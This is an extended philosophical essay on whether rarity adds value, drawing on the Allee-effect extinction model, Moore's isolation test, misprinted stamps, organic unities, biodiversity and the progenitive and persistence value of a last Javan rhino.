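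The two bowls of caviar were identical apart from their labels, so guests who thought the caviar labelled rare tasted better were wrong. But people aren't necessarily wrong to prefer an original painting to a perfect copy. Someone may know that the two look identical and still want the one Michelangelo painted, because they care who painted it. They aren't claiming to see a difference, so the lack of a visible one doesn't prove them wrong. The caviar study doesn't show how many people would feel this way, because the guests didn't know that the bowls were identical.

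### When rarity raises the price

A taste for rare things can also help to wipe them out. Economists used to expect hunting to stop before a species died out, because the last few animals would cost too much to find. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006) show in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* that hunting can continue until the species is extinct if the price rises as the animals become rarer. They call this the anthropogenic Allee effect, after the tendency of some species to breed or survive less well when few are left.

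In their model, anyone may hunt, and hunting increases when it is profitable and decreases when it isn't. The cost of catching one animal doubles each time the population halves. Suppose it is $100,000 divided by the number of animals left. If an animal always sells for $50, hunters start losing money when the population falls below 2,000, and it can recover. Now suppose buyers pay extra for rarity, so that the price is $50 plus $18 million divided by the square of the number left. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

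| Animals left | Cost of catching one | Price | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $33 | $52 | Hunting grows |
| 1,800 | $56 | $56 | Hunters break even |
| 1,000 | $100 | $68 | Hunting shrinks |
| 200 | $500 | $500 | Hunters break even |
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,850 | Hunting grows |
| 20 | $5,000 | $45,050 | Hunting grows faster |

The population can settle at around 1,800. But if disease or a bad winter takes it below 200, each animal killed makes the next one more profitable, and hunting continues until none are left. This happens only if the price rises above the cost of finding the last animals, which also increases as they become rarer.

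The Chinese bahaba, a large fish whose swim bladder is used in traditional medicine, is one real case. By the 1990s, boats were catching fewer than six a year, less than 1% of the 1960s catch, but 100 to 200 boats still fished for it. In 2001, when the species had almost disappeared, a swim bladder could sell for seven times its weight in gold.

The bahaba case shows that prices can keep up with the cost of finding the last few fish, but not that buyers wanted the fish because it was rare. They may have wanted the medicine and bid up the price as it ran out. A turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti is a better example of a taste for rarity. Soon after scientists described it, pet dealers began to treat it as a rarity, prices reached $1,500 to $2,000, and hunters nearly eliminated it in the wild. Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between price and rarity do not prove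 causation. Sturgeon are also an ambiguous case, because TRAFFIC, which monitors the wildlife trade, blames habitat damage as well as overfishing for their decline. It reports that 85% of sturgeon and paddlefish species are close to extinction despite trade controls and a boom in farming.

High prices for the last animals therefore don't show that people want the species to survive. A sum of preference satisfaction would include the preferences of people who want the species to survive as well as those of collectors, so it could be higher under a hunting ban even while prices were rising sharply.

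### Correcting preferences or treating them as evidence

The French ecologists regard the taste for rarity as a mistake. Courchamp and colleagues call the value people place on rarity "exaggerated", and the zoo study calls the preference "irrational". If they are right, economists should add up the preferences people would have without the mistake. This is easy enough for the caviar, because telling the guests about the can should remove any preference based on taste, and an economist could then value both bowls equally.

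Correcting the bird survey would be much harder. Suppose every bird matters equally. If $80 is the right amount for 2,000 birds, a household should pay $8,000 for 200,000. If $88 is right for 200,000, it should pay 88 cents for 2,000. The two corrections differ by a factor of about 90, and nothing in the survey favors either. To choose between them, an economist would already need to know roughly what a bird is worth, which is what the survey was meant to measure.

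Removing the whole premium for rarity could also remove real benefits. *Rarity and Endangerment* imagines a zoo visitor, Maria, who takes a bittersweet pleasure in seeing a Javan rhino because she knows so few are left. Her belief is true and her pleasure is part of her welfare. Valuing the rhino as if it were common would leave some of that welfare out of the sum.

The taste for rarity may instead be evidence of value that people detect imperfectly. James suspects that rarity adds nothing to the final value of Javan rhinos and only draws attention to the final value they would have anyway, though other philosophers disagree. If James is right, people may be undervaluing common animals rather than overvaluing rare ones, and the correction would be to value sparrows more. The flat answers about birds would also make some sense, because the people giving them could tell that the deaths mattered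 but had little idea how much.

The problem with this view is that almost any preference could count as an imperfect sign of something. The zoo visitors responded to false labels, so their behaviour can't show that they were detecting anything about the animals. We need some independent reason to think that people are good judges of a thing before we treat their preferences as evidence about it. A preference that survives accurate information and some reflection is better evidence than a visitor spending a few extra seconds at a tank.

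The choice between these views also affects the arithmetic. Suppose a million households would each pay £2 to restore the tapes, and we then learn that another million would too. If the value of restoration is the sum of preference satisfaction, it rises from £2 million to £4 million, because twice as many people would get what they want. If willingness to pay is instead evidence that the tapes have final value, the second million households should make the fund more confident that the tapes have this value, but they don't double it.

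The fund also should not treat everyone's willingness to pay as equally good evidence of what the tapes are worth. A few descendants who still understand some of the language would add little to the total if each would pay £2, but they may know far more about what is on the tapes than everyone else combined. If the fund decides on their advice that the tapes have final value, it can add that value to the households' gains. It should not also treat the £4 million as a measure of final value, because that would count the same payments twice.

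## Can a thing be valuable for its own sake because it is rare?

If the charitable fund decides that its tapes have final value, it still has to decide whether they have more of it because no other recordings survive. The philosopher G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* appeared in 1903, held that the value a thing has for its own sake depends only on its internal nature, so rarity cannot add to it. To find that value, he thought, we should imagine the thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would still be good.

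This test removes any value a thing gets from its surroundings, such as a bus ticket's usefulness on a bus. It also removes rarity, because in a world that contains one stamp and nothing else, a common stamp would be the only one of its kind, as a scarce misprint would be. Moore accepted the general consequence that anything exactly like a valuable thing must be valuable to the same degree.

### A stamp that lost its value without changing

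In 1965 the philosopher Monroe Beardsley described a sheet of stamps with part of the picture upside down. Collectors prize such a misprint because other stamps lack the error. Its value, Beardsley noted, "can be taken away, without altering the stamp at all" if the Post Office prints a few hundred million more like it.

The Post Office had done almost exactly that three years earlier. In October 1962 it issued a 4-cent stamp honouring Dag Hammarskjöld, and Leonard Sherman, a New Jersey collector, found a pane of 50 with the yellow ink upside down. According to Linn's Stamp News, officials decided that every collector should have a chance to own one. That November they issued 40,270,000 deliberate misprints, which destroyed the value of the originals without physically changing them.

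The prices collectors pay are a poor guide to final value, and they may not even track rarity closely. The most famous American misprint is the Inverted Jenny, a 1918 stamp that shows an aeroplane upside down. A curator quoted in Smithsonian Magazine says that collectors don't consider its 100 copies particularly rare, and attributes the price largely to the romance of early aviation.

Philosophers also disagree about what Beardsley took the stamp to show. Bradford reads him as saying the stamp is valuable for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, who quote his argument, report that he declined to say so, apparently because a thing could not lose that kind of value without changing. They object that this reason assumes Moore was right, which is the point in dispute.

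### The argument from rarity

Christine Korsgaard's "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983) separated the question of whether a thing's value has its source in the thing itself from the question of whether we value the thing for its own sake. Moore had treated these as one question. Her examples include mink coats and enamelled frying pans. Someone might want a mink coat for its own sake, as they might want travel or peace of mind, although nobody would care about coats if they didn't keep people warm.

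Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that "source" is ambiguous. A chess move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but also because people adopted the rules of chess. Similarly, human desires might give a painting its value, even though people value it for its colours. Moore's principle concerns only the features a thing is valued for, so it could be true even if all value depends on desire.

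A real counterexample needs a relational feature *for which* a thing is valuable, and rarity looks like one. John O'Neill wrote in 1992 that if any property is irreducibly relational, rarity is. Jonathan Dancy's example is a book that becomes more valuable when the only other copy burns. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a thing is rare depends on what else exists, so rarity is a relational property.
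2. Some things have final value partly because they are rare.
3. Therefore some final value rests partly on relational properties, and final value need not be intrinsic in the strict sense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone disputes premise 1, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. The philosophers who made the argument famous say surprisingly little in favour of that premise. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, claims only that we should "leave open" the possibility that relational properties matter in this way. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen set aside whether it is plausible to value things for their rarity. They mention a doubt from Michael Zimmerman, who notes that a stamp's usefulness for communication is also a relational property. That usefulness makes the stamp valuable, but not for its own sake, and the doubt is whether rarity is any different.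 They call this "a fair worry" but do not answer it.

Moore's critics don't need rarity to refute his principle, because they have other examples, such as Princess Diana's dress. Moore could be wrong about the dress even if rarity never added value to anything. So the defeat of his principle doesn't show that the fund's tapes gain final value by being the last.

### Does the value belong to the thing or to a fact about it?

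Moore's defenders can grant that rarity matters and still keep his principle. Dussault (2014), in *Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value*, examines a version of this reply from Zimmerman and Jonas Olson. They hold that final value belongs to the state of affairs that a rare stamp exists, not to the stamp itself. Rarity relates the stamp to other stamps, but it is internal to that state of affairs, so the state of affairs can have intrinsic value.

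Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this reverses the order of explanation. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, it is good because the wilderness is valuable. They also ask which state of affairs is supposed to be good in the case of the dress. It might be that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that someone has made it. Perhaps nothing about its existence is good, and only its deliberate destruction would be bad.

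In the Swedish essay *Tings förhållande till värden*, Persson (2001) replies that the wilderness and its existence both get their value from the same features, such as being untouched, so neither value comes first. It is good that the wilderness continues to exist for as long as it has those features and they make it valuable. This answers the question of which value comes first, but Persson also assumes that to value a thing is always to value something's being the case. Elizabeth Anderson gives a good example against this assumption: a person who loves a gravely ill friend may hope that the friend dies quickly. It is hard to describe that love as valuing the friend's continued existence.

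The fund does not need to settle whether value belongs to things or to facts about them. As Kagan noted, someone who thinks that only facts have value can accept all his examples and Moore's principle. If it is good that the last recordings of a language exist, their rarity counts whether the value belongs to the tapes or to the fact that they exist.

### Rarity as an amplifier

Hassan, in *Does Rarity Confer Value?*, distinguishes three claims: that rarity is enough to make a thing valuable, that it always counts in a thing's favour, and that it sometimes does. Bradford's corkscrew toothbrush is a counterexample to the first, since it is rare but hardly anyone thinks it has final value. The example of a uniquely sadistic killer makes the second hard to believe. The third is weak, but it is all that premise 2 requires.

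Most defenders explain why rarity only sometimes adds value by saying that it amplifies value already there. Beardsley and Kagan both suggest this. Tenen (2020), in *No Intrinsic Value?*, defends the idea that nature can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, as heirlooms may be. In a passage quoted in *Rarity and Endangerment*, Tenen suggests that rarity makes good things, including animals and species, more valuable, but may not do so for neutral or bad things.

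Stamps are hard to explain on this view, because an ordinary stamp is only a means of posting a letter and seems to have no final value for rarity to amplify. Bradford replies that old stamps have final value as relics of a past culture. A Roman coin, for example, has this kind of value even though thousands survive. This reply works better for a stamp from 1918 than for a newly printed misprint, which is not yet a relic.

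Rarity could also depend on other value in more than one way. Hassan distinguishes a modifier, which changes the weight of existing value, from a ground, which supplies value of its own but may do so only under certain conditions. Kant held that happiness is good only in a person of good will, so a torturer's enjoyment makes things worse. In a decent person, though, the happiness itself is good. Rarity could similarly add value of its own, but only to things that are already good.

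In the table below, the modifier doubles a thing's value and the conditional ground adds 50 units. All the figures are invented.

| Rare item | Value if it were common | Rarity doubles value | Rarity adds 50 if the item is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Roman coin | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Corkscrew toothbrush | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hideous clear-cut | −100 | −200 | −100 |

It matters most for minor goods whether rarity adds a fixed amount to their value or multiplies it. A museum that added 50 units to the value of each rare coin would spend far more on rare but unimportant coins than a museum that doubled each one's value.

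Persson's example of a clear-cut raises a problem for the whole approach. A hideously felled forest doesn't seem worse for being the only one of its kind. Nor does it get better or worse in itself when loggers clear another, though the two together are worse than one. Defenders can follow Tenen and say that rarity amplifies only the value of good things, but Persson finds this asymmetry odd.

Persson offers a simpler explanation based on the view that physical things are valuable only as sources of experience. When only one violin of a certain kind is left, everyone who wants to hear that kind must go to it, so more depends on it. Nobody has to visit the last hideous clear-cut. This explains the asymmetry without giving rarity any role in final value, and a sum of welfare would already count the violin's extra importance. Kant's example shows that value can depend on conditions of this kind,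 but doesn't explain why it should depend on rarity.

### Few in number, or unlike the rest

The amplifier view also needs an account of what rarity is. Bradford defines an object as qualitatively unique if it differs in some respect from all other members of its class, and those others are similar to each other. An object is qualitatively rare if it is one of a very small number of similar objects that differ from the rest of the class, and the rest are also alike. The 100 Inverted Jennys are qualitatively rare because they differ from a large run of correctly printed stamps. Snowflakes don't meet either definition because they are all different, so there is no majority of similar snowflakes for a few to differ from.

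Because the definition depends on resemblance, rarity comes in degrees, and a thing's rarity can change even if the number of things like it stays the same. Javan rhinos are rare among rhinos because most other rhinos are alike in ways that Javan rhinos are not. If every other species of rhino died out, there would be no majority for Javan rhinos to differ from. We would then have to call them rare among large mammals, or use a different definition. James calls a species rare when few individuals exist worldwide.

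Counting individuals can miss how unusual a thing is. Kawall, in *Environmental Diversity and the Value of the Unusual*, compares a large, healthy population of elephants with a subspecies of ant that lives in a few small colonies and has slightly longer legs than its relatives. The ants are rarer, but the elephants are more unusual. If being unusual is what matters, there is a reason to protect elephants long before their numbers fall. Similarly, John Cage's music remains unusual no matter how many CDs of it people make.

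Kawall thinks we should value the unusual for its own sake. One objection is that we would have to create bizarre new species simply because they were different. Kawall reasonably replies that we would have a reason to do so, but one easily outweighed, for instance by the suffering of the new animals. But Kawall's main reasons for valuing unusual things are that they give pleasure, hold people's attention and make them want to learn. Those are benefits to people, so they are better evidence of instrumental value than of final value.

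Bradford doesn't accept that qualitative uniqueness adds final value either, because it would follow that there is some reason to destroy the duplicates.

### Has the rhino become precious, or has someone noticed it?

In *Rarity and Endangerment*, a zoo visitor named Maria starts to think of a rhino called Tukul as precious when the keeper tells her how few like him are left. On the amplifier view, she has learned a fact that makes Tukul more valuable for his own sake. James, citing the environmental philosopher Gill Aitken, suspects that rarity only draws attention, in which case Maria has noticed value that was already there.

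James presents this as a plausible impression and doesn't argue for it at length. The rest of the paper supports it by finding other ways in which rare animals matter more. The main one is progenitive value, an animal's value as a means of preserving its species by breeding. A fertile rhino affects the survival of its species far more when it is one of three than when it is one of thousands.

Progenitive value usually rises as numbers fall, so people could easily mistake it for an effect of rarity. But an animal can become rarer while its progenitive value falls. Suppose that Tukul and two females are the last Javan rhinos, and both females die without offspring. Tukul is now rarer than ever, but his progenitive value has collapsed because he has no mate. If Maria finds him even more precious, she must be responding to something other than progenitive value, such as the fact that the species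 will die out when he does.

Attention cannot explain every case. A scholar who has spent years studying both copies of Dancy's book learns nothing new about the qualities of one when the other burns. The surviving copy may matter more because it is the only place to read the text, but a perfect scan would remove that reason. If the scholar still thinks, with a scan available, that the survivor has become more valuable for its own sake, James and Aitken would have to call that a mistake. It could be one, as it was for the guests who preferred the taste of identical caviar under a rarer name, but James and Aitken need a separate argument to show that it is.

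Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues more broadly that the best-known examples of relational final value rest on a confusion. One is Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Tucker argues that if the pen has final value, it is because the pen was a means to something good, and it was valuable as a means only because what it helped bring about was valuable. The pen's value therefore comes from the value of something else, which every account of final value that Tucker examines rules out. The example of Diana's dress fails for the same reason, since the dress's value depends on the value of her life and would be different if she had been a villain.

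Tucker concludes that these objects have sentimental value, which is value *for* the people whose feelings they stir. *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes*, a 2016 post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, described the separation of final from intrinsic value as "now widely accepted", so Tucker was arguing against the prevailing view.

The argument does not apply to rarity, however. Tukul is rare because there are few other Javan rhinos, and he would be just as rare if the others were worthless. If rarity amplifies value, it amplifies Tukul's own value. Tucker doesn't discuss rarity and concedes that the argument may not cover some examples, such as O'Neill's forest untouched by human hands. The last rhino is therefore a better counterexample to Moore than the more famous dress.

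Tucker also objects that these philosophers slide from saying that people value something to saying that it is valuable, and this objection does apply to rarity. Dussault is more willing to trust people's attitudes. Dussault holds that to be valuable is to be fitting to favour, so the burden of proof is on Moore's side because people seem to treasure rare things for their own sake. But a sincere attitude can still be unfitting. The false signs at the Paris zoo made people keener to see ordinary chipmunks, which gives some reason to doubt their attitudes to rarity in particular.

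### Rare people

If rarity amplifies the value of good things, it might also amplify the value of people. Hassan finds something like this view in Nietzsche, who constantly associates greatness with being exceptional and writes that "what can be common has ever but little value". Rarity might only be a sign of what Nietzsche admires, since few people achieve difficult things, but Hassan argues that Nietzsche can also be read as making rarity part of greatness. On this reading, rarity adds value only in combination with other goods, such as independence from prevailing values or exceptional achievement. Hassan admits that the texts don't settle which reading is right.

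The two readings have different implications for a world with a hundred Goethes, all producing identical work. If rarity is only a sign of greatness, each is as great as the one we had, but if it is part of greatness, each is less valuable and perhaps none is great. Hassan accepts this, arguing that greatness requires a contrast with a majority who are not great. Even so, the world need not be worse. Suppose a Goethe is worth 100 units and being the only one adds 50. One Goethe is then worth 150, but a hundred are together worth 10,000.

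The readings also draw two objections from Nietzsche's hostility to equality. The first is that societies committed to equality discourage talented people from achieving much. This is a claim about causes, and a society that treated everyone as equals and still produced Goethes would refute it. The second is that equal worth leaves no room for greatness, because nobody can be exceptional if nobody ranks above anyone else. Evidence about talent could not answer this objection, and raising everyone to Goethe's level would make the problem worse.

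Hassan is interpreting Nietzsche, not recommending his politics, but anyone who applies the amplifier view to animals or tapes needs a way to avoid this conclusion. Otherwise the last two speakers of a language would each be worth more than a speaker of English, and the fund might have a reason to save their lives first. One way is to distinguish a person's achievements or knowledge from the person's claim to equal concern. The speakers' knowledge may be more valuable because so few people have it, but a unit of welfare still counts the same whoever receives it.

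### Scoring items one by one

The simplest objective that includes final value gives each item a fixed score and adds up the scores. This is enough if Moore is right and only individual things have final value. The fund's tapes would then have the same final value whether or not a university holds another 2,400 hours of the language, unless the whole collection has value beyond that of its parts.

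James and Aitken's view also allows fixed scores for final value, as long as assessors don't set them too low for common animals. The effects of rarity on breeding or on visitors' pleasure belong elsewhere in the calculation, and they do change with the number of animals.

On the amplifier view, an item's score depends on how many others exist. Suppose a Javan rhino would be worth 10 units if the species were abundant, and rarity multiplies this by 1 + 3/n, where n is the number alive. With 60 alive, each is worth 10.5. With two alive, each is worth 25, and a sole survivor is worth 40. The scores still add up to a total, which is 10n + 30 as long as any rhino survives, but a rhino's score no longer equals the value lost if it dies. When one of the last two rhinos dies, the total falls from 50 to 40, a loss of 10 rather than 25, because the survivor's score rises by 15.

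The exact formula relating value to rarity matters. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott wrote in 1980 that the preciousness of an individual deer is inversely proportional to the population. Taken literally, this makes each of n deer worth k/n for some constant k, so the whole population is worth k whether it has two deer or two million. James rejects the claim for a different reason: a tremendously harmful organism would not obviously gain value by becoming rarer.

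Zimmerman and Olson's approach makes fixed scores possible again by assigning them to states of affairs rather than to individual rhinos. The state in which a rhino is one of only two could always be worth 25, and the state in which it is the only one could always be worth 40. When one of the pair dies, two states worth 25 disappear and one worth 40 replaces them, so the total falls from 50 to 40, as before. The scores are fixed only because each state's description includes the number of other rhinos, so assigning a score still requires counting them.

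Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that we might think people should preserve Diana's dress because it is valuable, without thinking that the world is better for containing it. No scoring of outcomes could capture this kind of value. If the fund's tapes had it, their final value would give people a reason to look after them but would add nothing to the score of an outcome in which they survive.

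## Is a rare thing valuable for what it adds to a larger whole?

On Moore's view, a rhino cannot become more valuable in itself when other rhinos die. But Moore also thought that a whole can be worth far more than its parts are worth separately. The last Javan rhino might therefore matter for what it adds to the living world as a whole, even if its own value has not changed.

### Wholes and their parts

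Moore introduced this idea in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. His principle of organic unities is that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His main example was the experience of beauty. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little or no value, and that being conscious isn't worth much by itself, since people are conscious of plenty of dull things. But he thought that being conscious of something beautiful is very good.

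Suppose the three volumes of an old novel are worth 10 units each on their own, and the complete set is worth 60. In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore distinguished two kinds of value that apply to this case. The set's value "as a whole" is the extra 30, which arises only from the combination. Its value "on the whole" is the full 60, which also includes the value of the separate volumes.

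The distinction matters most when the parts are bad, as in Moore's example of punishment. If a crime is worth −10, the criminal's suffering is worth −6, and the combination of the two has a value of 12 as a whole, then the situation is worth −4 on the whole, which is less bad than either evil alone. Moore saw no reason to think that punishment is ever good on the whole.

He also denied that a part gains any value by belonging to a valuable whole. That would be like concluding that each stone is two because there are two stones. He wrote that to have value "merely as a part" is "equivalent to having no value at ...". The American philosopher C. I. Lewis was more willing to attribute value to the part. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he used "contributory value" for what an experience adds to the whole life in which it occurs, and he thought a life can be worth either more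 or less than the sum of its moments.

A sum of welfare can include wholes like these if each is part of one person's life. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) describes theories on which what is good for someone is a whole that combines pleasure and knowledge, rather than either one alone. An economist could score each life by such a theory and then add up the scores. But the diversity of species or languages is not part of anyone's life, so scoring lives differently would not include it in the total.

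### Two ways to divide the same total

*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (Hurka 1998) distinguishes two readings of Moore's principle of organic unities. On the holistic reading, which was Moore's own, parts keep their value when they enter a whole, and the whole may add further value. On the conditional reading, which Korsgaard has defended, the parts change in value when they enter the whole, so the whole adds none.

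The formula used earlier for rhinos, in which rarity multiplies a value of 10 by 1 + 3/n, fits the conditional reading. We get the same totals if every rhino is always worth 10 and the existence of the species adds 30.

| Rhinos alive | Conditional: each rhino | Holistic: each rhino | Holistic: the species as a whole | Total on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.5 | 10 | 30 | 630 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
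| 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

On both readings, the death of one of the last two rhinos reduces overall value by 10, and the death of the survivor reduces it by 40. The readings differ only on what has the value. On the conditional reading, the last rhino has become four times as valuable as a rhino in an abundant species. On the holistic reading, its own value has not changed, but the species now depends on it alone. Hurka argues that the two readings can always agree on the overall value of a state of affairs, though one may express a particular view more naturally than the other.

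Anyone who only wants to rank outcomes can ignore the dispute about whether rarity amplifies a rhino's value, but it matters to someone who thinks, as Bradford does, that we should cherish some valuable things and not merely promote value. On the conditional reading, a keeper should cherish the last rhino more than before, while on the holistic reading the extra concern should be for the species.

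Philosophers still disagree about which reading is right. *Are there organic unities?* (Dancy 2003) uses a link between values and reasons to argue that a thing's value can change with its context. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) defends Moore using a link that Dancy accepts, and adds that letting values vary multiplies them needlessly. Since both sides rely on the link between values and reasons, that link seems unlikely to settle the dispute by itself.

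On either reading, we cannot find the value of the whole by adding up what would be lost without each part. Losing any one of the novel's three volumes would reduce the set's value from 60 to 20, a loss of 40. The three losses add up to 120, twice what the set is worth. With two rhinos, the total is too low. Losing either would reduce the value by 10, so the losses add up to 20, but the pair is worth 50.

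Some philosophers defend the idea that a whole's value is the sum of its parts' values by restricting which things can have value. Pleasure in another person's suffering, for example, seems bad, even though pleasure is supposed to be good. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes Zimmerman's answer that "being pleased" is too vague to have any value, and that only a more detailed state, such as being pleased at someone's pain, can have value. On this view, the whole has no parts with values of their own, so there is no sum for its value to differ from.

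This works less well for diversity, because the detailed state would have to describe every species in the world, leaving only one item in the sum and nothing to add to it. *The Significance of Value Additivity* argues that whether values add up matters only when parts and wholes can exist independently, as material objects can. Rhinos and books clearly meet this condition.

### Species and the variety of life

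Ben Bradley's "The value of endangered species" (2001) applies this reasoning to extinction. *The Problem of Value in an Ethics of Speices* (2009), a blog essay that summarises Bradley's argument, compares a species to a dab of paint, which may be ugly or worthless by itself but contributes to a masterpiece. On this view, a species likewise has value for what it contributes to the world's diversity.

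Bradley combines this with the philosopher Franz Brentano's principle that, other things being equal, it is better to combine different things than similar ones. Roderick Chisholm's example was that contemplating a painting and a piece of music seems better than contemplating two identical paintings, even if the music is slightly less good than the painting it replaces.

Suppose each species adds 1 unit to the value of the world's diversity, and each larger group, such as the reptiles, adds another 20 as long as any of its species survives. Losing the last alligator would normally reduce that value by 1. If it were also the last reptile, the loss would be 21. Bradley's account explains why the second loss seems worse without assuming that alligators have any value apart from their contribution. It also implies that if a new species eventually replaced them, the world would still have been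 less valuable in the meantime.

How much a rare thing adds depends on which whole is being considered. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, points out that a place can lose a species that survives elsewhere. A wood that loses its last nightingales becomes less diverse, but the number of species in the world stays the same. Someone who values only global diversity has no reason to regret this loss unless it makes the species more likely to go extinct.

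In a world of a million species, losing one that adds 1 unit would reduce the total by only 0.0001%. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that diversity therefore can't explain why some environmentalists worry so much about every extinction. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, reply that diversity need not be the only thing of value. That is enough to defend their own view, but Bradley's account relies on diversity to explain why species matter. Bradley could say that the diversity of life is so valuable that a millionth of it is still a lot, but that claim would need support, which Brentano's principle doesn't provide because it applies only when other things are equal.

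The forum post *What is the value of a species?* doubts that people value diversity at all, since many would happily eradicate disease-carrying mosquitoes. But those people may value diversity and think that preventing disease matters more. The post also observes that people show little concern about breeding new species or reclassifying existing ones. This raises a different problem, because if biologists decide that one kind of beetle is really two, the number of species rises although no beetle has changed. A plausible account of diversity's value has to be based on the differences between living things, which a list of species may record badly.

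### Variety among bad things

Diversity can also increase when things get worse. Some philosophers observe that a mostly healthy population becomes more diverse if more people are sick, as does a mostly rich population if more people are poor. Baum and Owe answer that these are differences in amount, whereas people who value biodiversity care about differences in kind. Nobody prefers one ecosystem with 2,000 animals and another with 1,000 to two ecosystems with 2,000 each just because the numbers differ.

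That deals with poverty, but a second deadly virus is a new kind of thing and doesn't seem to improve the world in any respect. Baum and Owe have trouble with a similar case, in which three people must suffer excruciating pain, either all of the same type or of different types. They tentatively think it would be better for all three pains to be of the same type.

One response is that variety improves only collections of good things. This excludes the virus, but it also excludes any species with no value of its own, and Bradley's account was attractive because it didn't require a species to have such value. It would be better to exclude only bad things. An unremarkable beetle could then contribute to the whole as an indifferent patch of colour contributes to a painting. Moore thought that a very valuable whole might consist entirely of indifferent things.

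Adding even good or neutral things might not always improve the whole. Katie McShane imagines a world with so many different kinds of things that it has hardly any unity. Baum and Owe suggest that the harm in such a world is instrumental, because it affects how ecosystems function. On Moore's principle, though, too much variety could make the whole worse directly, as one colour too many can spoil a picture.

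### Does diversity have final value?

According to the blog essay, Bradley gives practically no reason to value diversity beyond its intuitive appeal. But Heathwood notes that a varied life may seem better only because sameness is boring, and boredom would already lower a world's total welfare.

Baum and Owe try to remove such effects with a version of Moore's isolation test. They imagine that the universe is about to disappear, except for a capsule that can hold three objects that nobody will ever see. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. They concede that this preference might reflect the objects' connection to human civilisation, so they also imagine three unknown kinds of thing that can exist only inside the capsule. Again they would choose one of each over three of the same kind, and they conclude that diversity is valuable in itself.

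The second version introduces a new difficulty, because someone who knows nothing about the objects has a reason to hedge. Suppose each kind independently has an even chance of being worth 0 or 10 units an item. Three blarghs would be worth either 0 or 30, for an average of 15. One of each also averages 15, but has only a one-in-eight chance of being worth nothing. A cautious person would therefore choose the mixture even if they placed no value on diversity.

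Other philosophers deny on principle that diversity has final value, or value for its own sake. Some reserve such value for beings to whom we have duties, and others hold that individual things can have it but variety can't. Morrow replies that both groups use a stronger notion of final value than most people have in mind. In the weak sense Morrow defends, a thing has final value if it is valuable or valued for reasons other than its usefulness. People value beauty in this way, even though it is a property and not an object.

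Morrow's positive case is partly an appeal to caution. Many thoughtful people value biodiversity for its own sake, and Morrow argues that ignoring something valuable is a moral error, while protecting something worthless may be only a practical hardship. But if the charitable fund restores its tapes, 2,000 people will go without hearing aids, and they will do so for nothing if the tapes are worthless. The fund therefore has a reason to take diversity seriously, but overvaluing it can still harm people.

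### What depends on Tukul

Even if the diversity of species matters, the number of species stays the same when one of several rhinos dies. So Bradley's account needs supplementing to explain why an individual rhino matters more when few are left. *Rarity and Endangerment* supplies most of what is missing. James assumes only that the extinction of Javan rhinos within the next 50 years or so would be bad, for whatever reason. Bradley's appeal to diversity is one possible reason, and the distress of people who love rhinos is another.

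Suppose only three fertile Javan rhinos are left, a male named Tukul and two females, and the survival of the species is worth 100 units. The species has a 40% chance of lasting 50 years if all three live, 25% if one female dies, and none if Tukul dies. (The percentages are invented, and James notes that so small a population would probably die out quickly.) The expected loss from Tukul's death is then 40 units, compared with 15 for each female. These amounts are the animals' progenitive value, or what they are worth as breeders.

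If both females die without offspring, Tukul becomes rarer, but his progenitive value falls from 40 to zero, or to nearly zero if scientists might use his cells to breed more rhinos. James gives another example, in which 99 males and one female remain. When the female dies, every male becomes rarer and loses progenitive value.

As the last rhino of his species, Tukul gains what James calls persistence value, because the species continues to exist for exactly as long as he does. His being alive now constitutes the species' continued existence, rather than causing it in the way that breeding would cause there to be more rhinos. If there were five rhinos, no individual would have persistence value, since the species could survive the death of any one of them, but the population as a whole would.

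Persistence value may be small. If what matters is an evolutionary lineage that took millions of years to develop, it hardly matters whether the lineage ends this year or in 20 years. People who love rhinos may care much more about those 20 years.

James also considers constitutive value, the value Tukul has as part of a valuable species. He makes up a third of the living population when there are three rhinos and all of it when he is alone, so this value seems to rise as the others die. But that assumes species are large scattered objects with animals as their parts, a respectable but disputed view. Even on that view, a species may include its dead members as well as its living ones. Tukul would then be a smaller part of it than a rhino born in 1800 was, because the species has gained members since.

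Finally, Tukul may have lifeworld value. A lifeworld is the world as a particular creature experiences it, and James tentatively suggests that it is bad when one disappears. Other Javan rhinos presumably experience things much as Tukul does, so much of his lifeworld would survive his death as long as they were alive. His death would be worse if he were the last Javan rhino, because less of his lifeworld would survive, and worse still if no rhinos of any species remained.

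| Kind of value | With two fertile females | When Tukul is the last |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | He is a third of the living population | He is all of it |
| Progenitive | High | Little or none |
| Persistence | None | The species lasts only as long as he does |
| Lifeworld | Other rhinos share much of his experience | No other Javan rhino shares it |

Progenitive values overlap because they attribute the same loss to different animals, so an assessor shouldn't just add them to the value of the species. In the three-rhino example, the progenitive values of 40, 15 and 15 add up to 70, although the chance of saving the species is worth only 40.

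This account doesn't assume that rarity is good. If the extinction of Javan rhinos would be bad, more depends on each breeding animal when there are few. The account also explains why rarity doesn't improve everything. If the extinction of some harmful parasite would be good, a fertile parasite has negative progenitive value, and killing it does more good when it is one of the last. The amplifier view requires a special exception for bad things.

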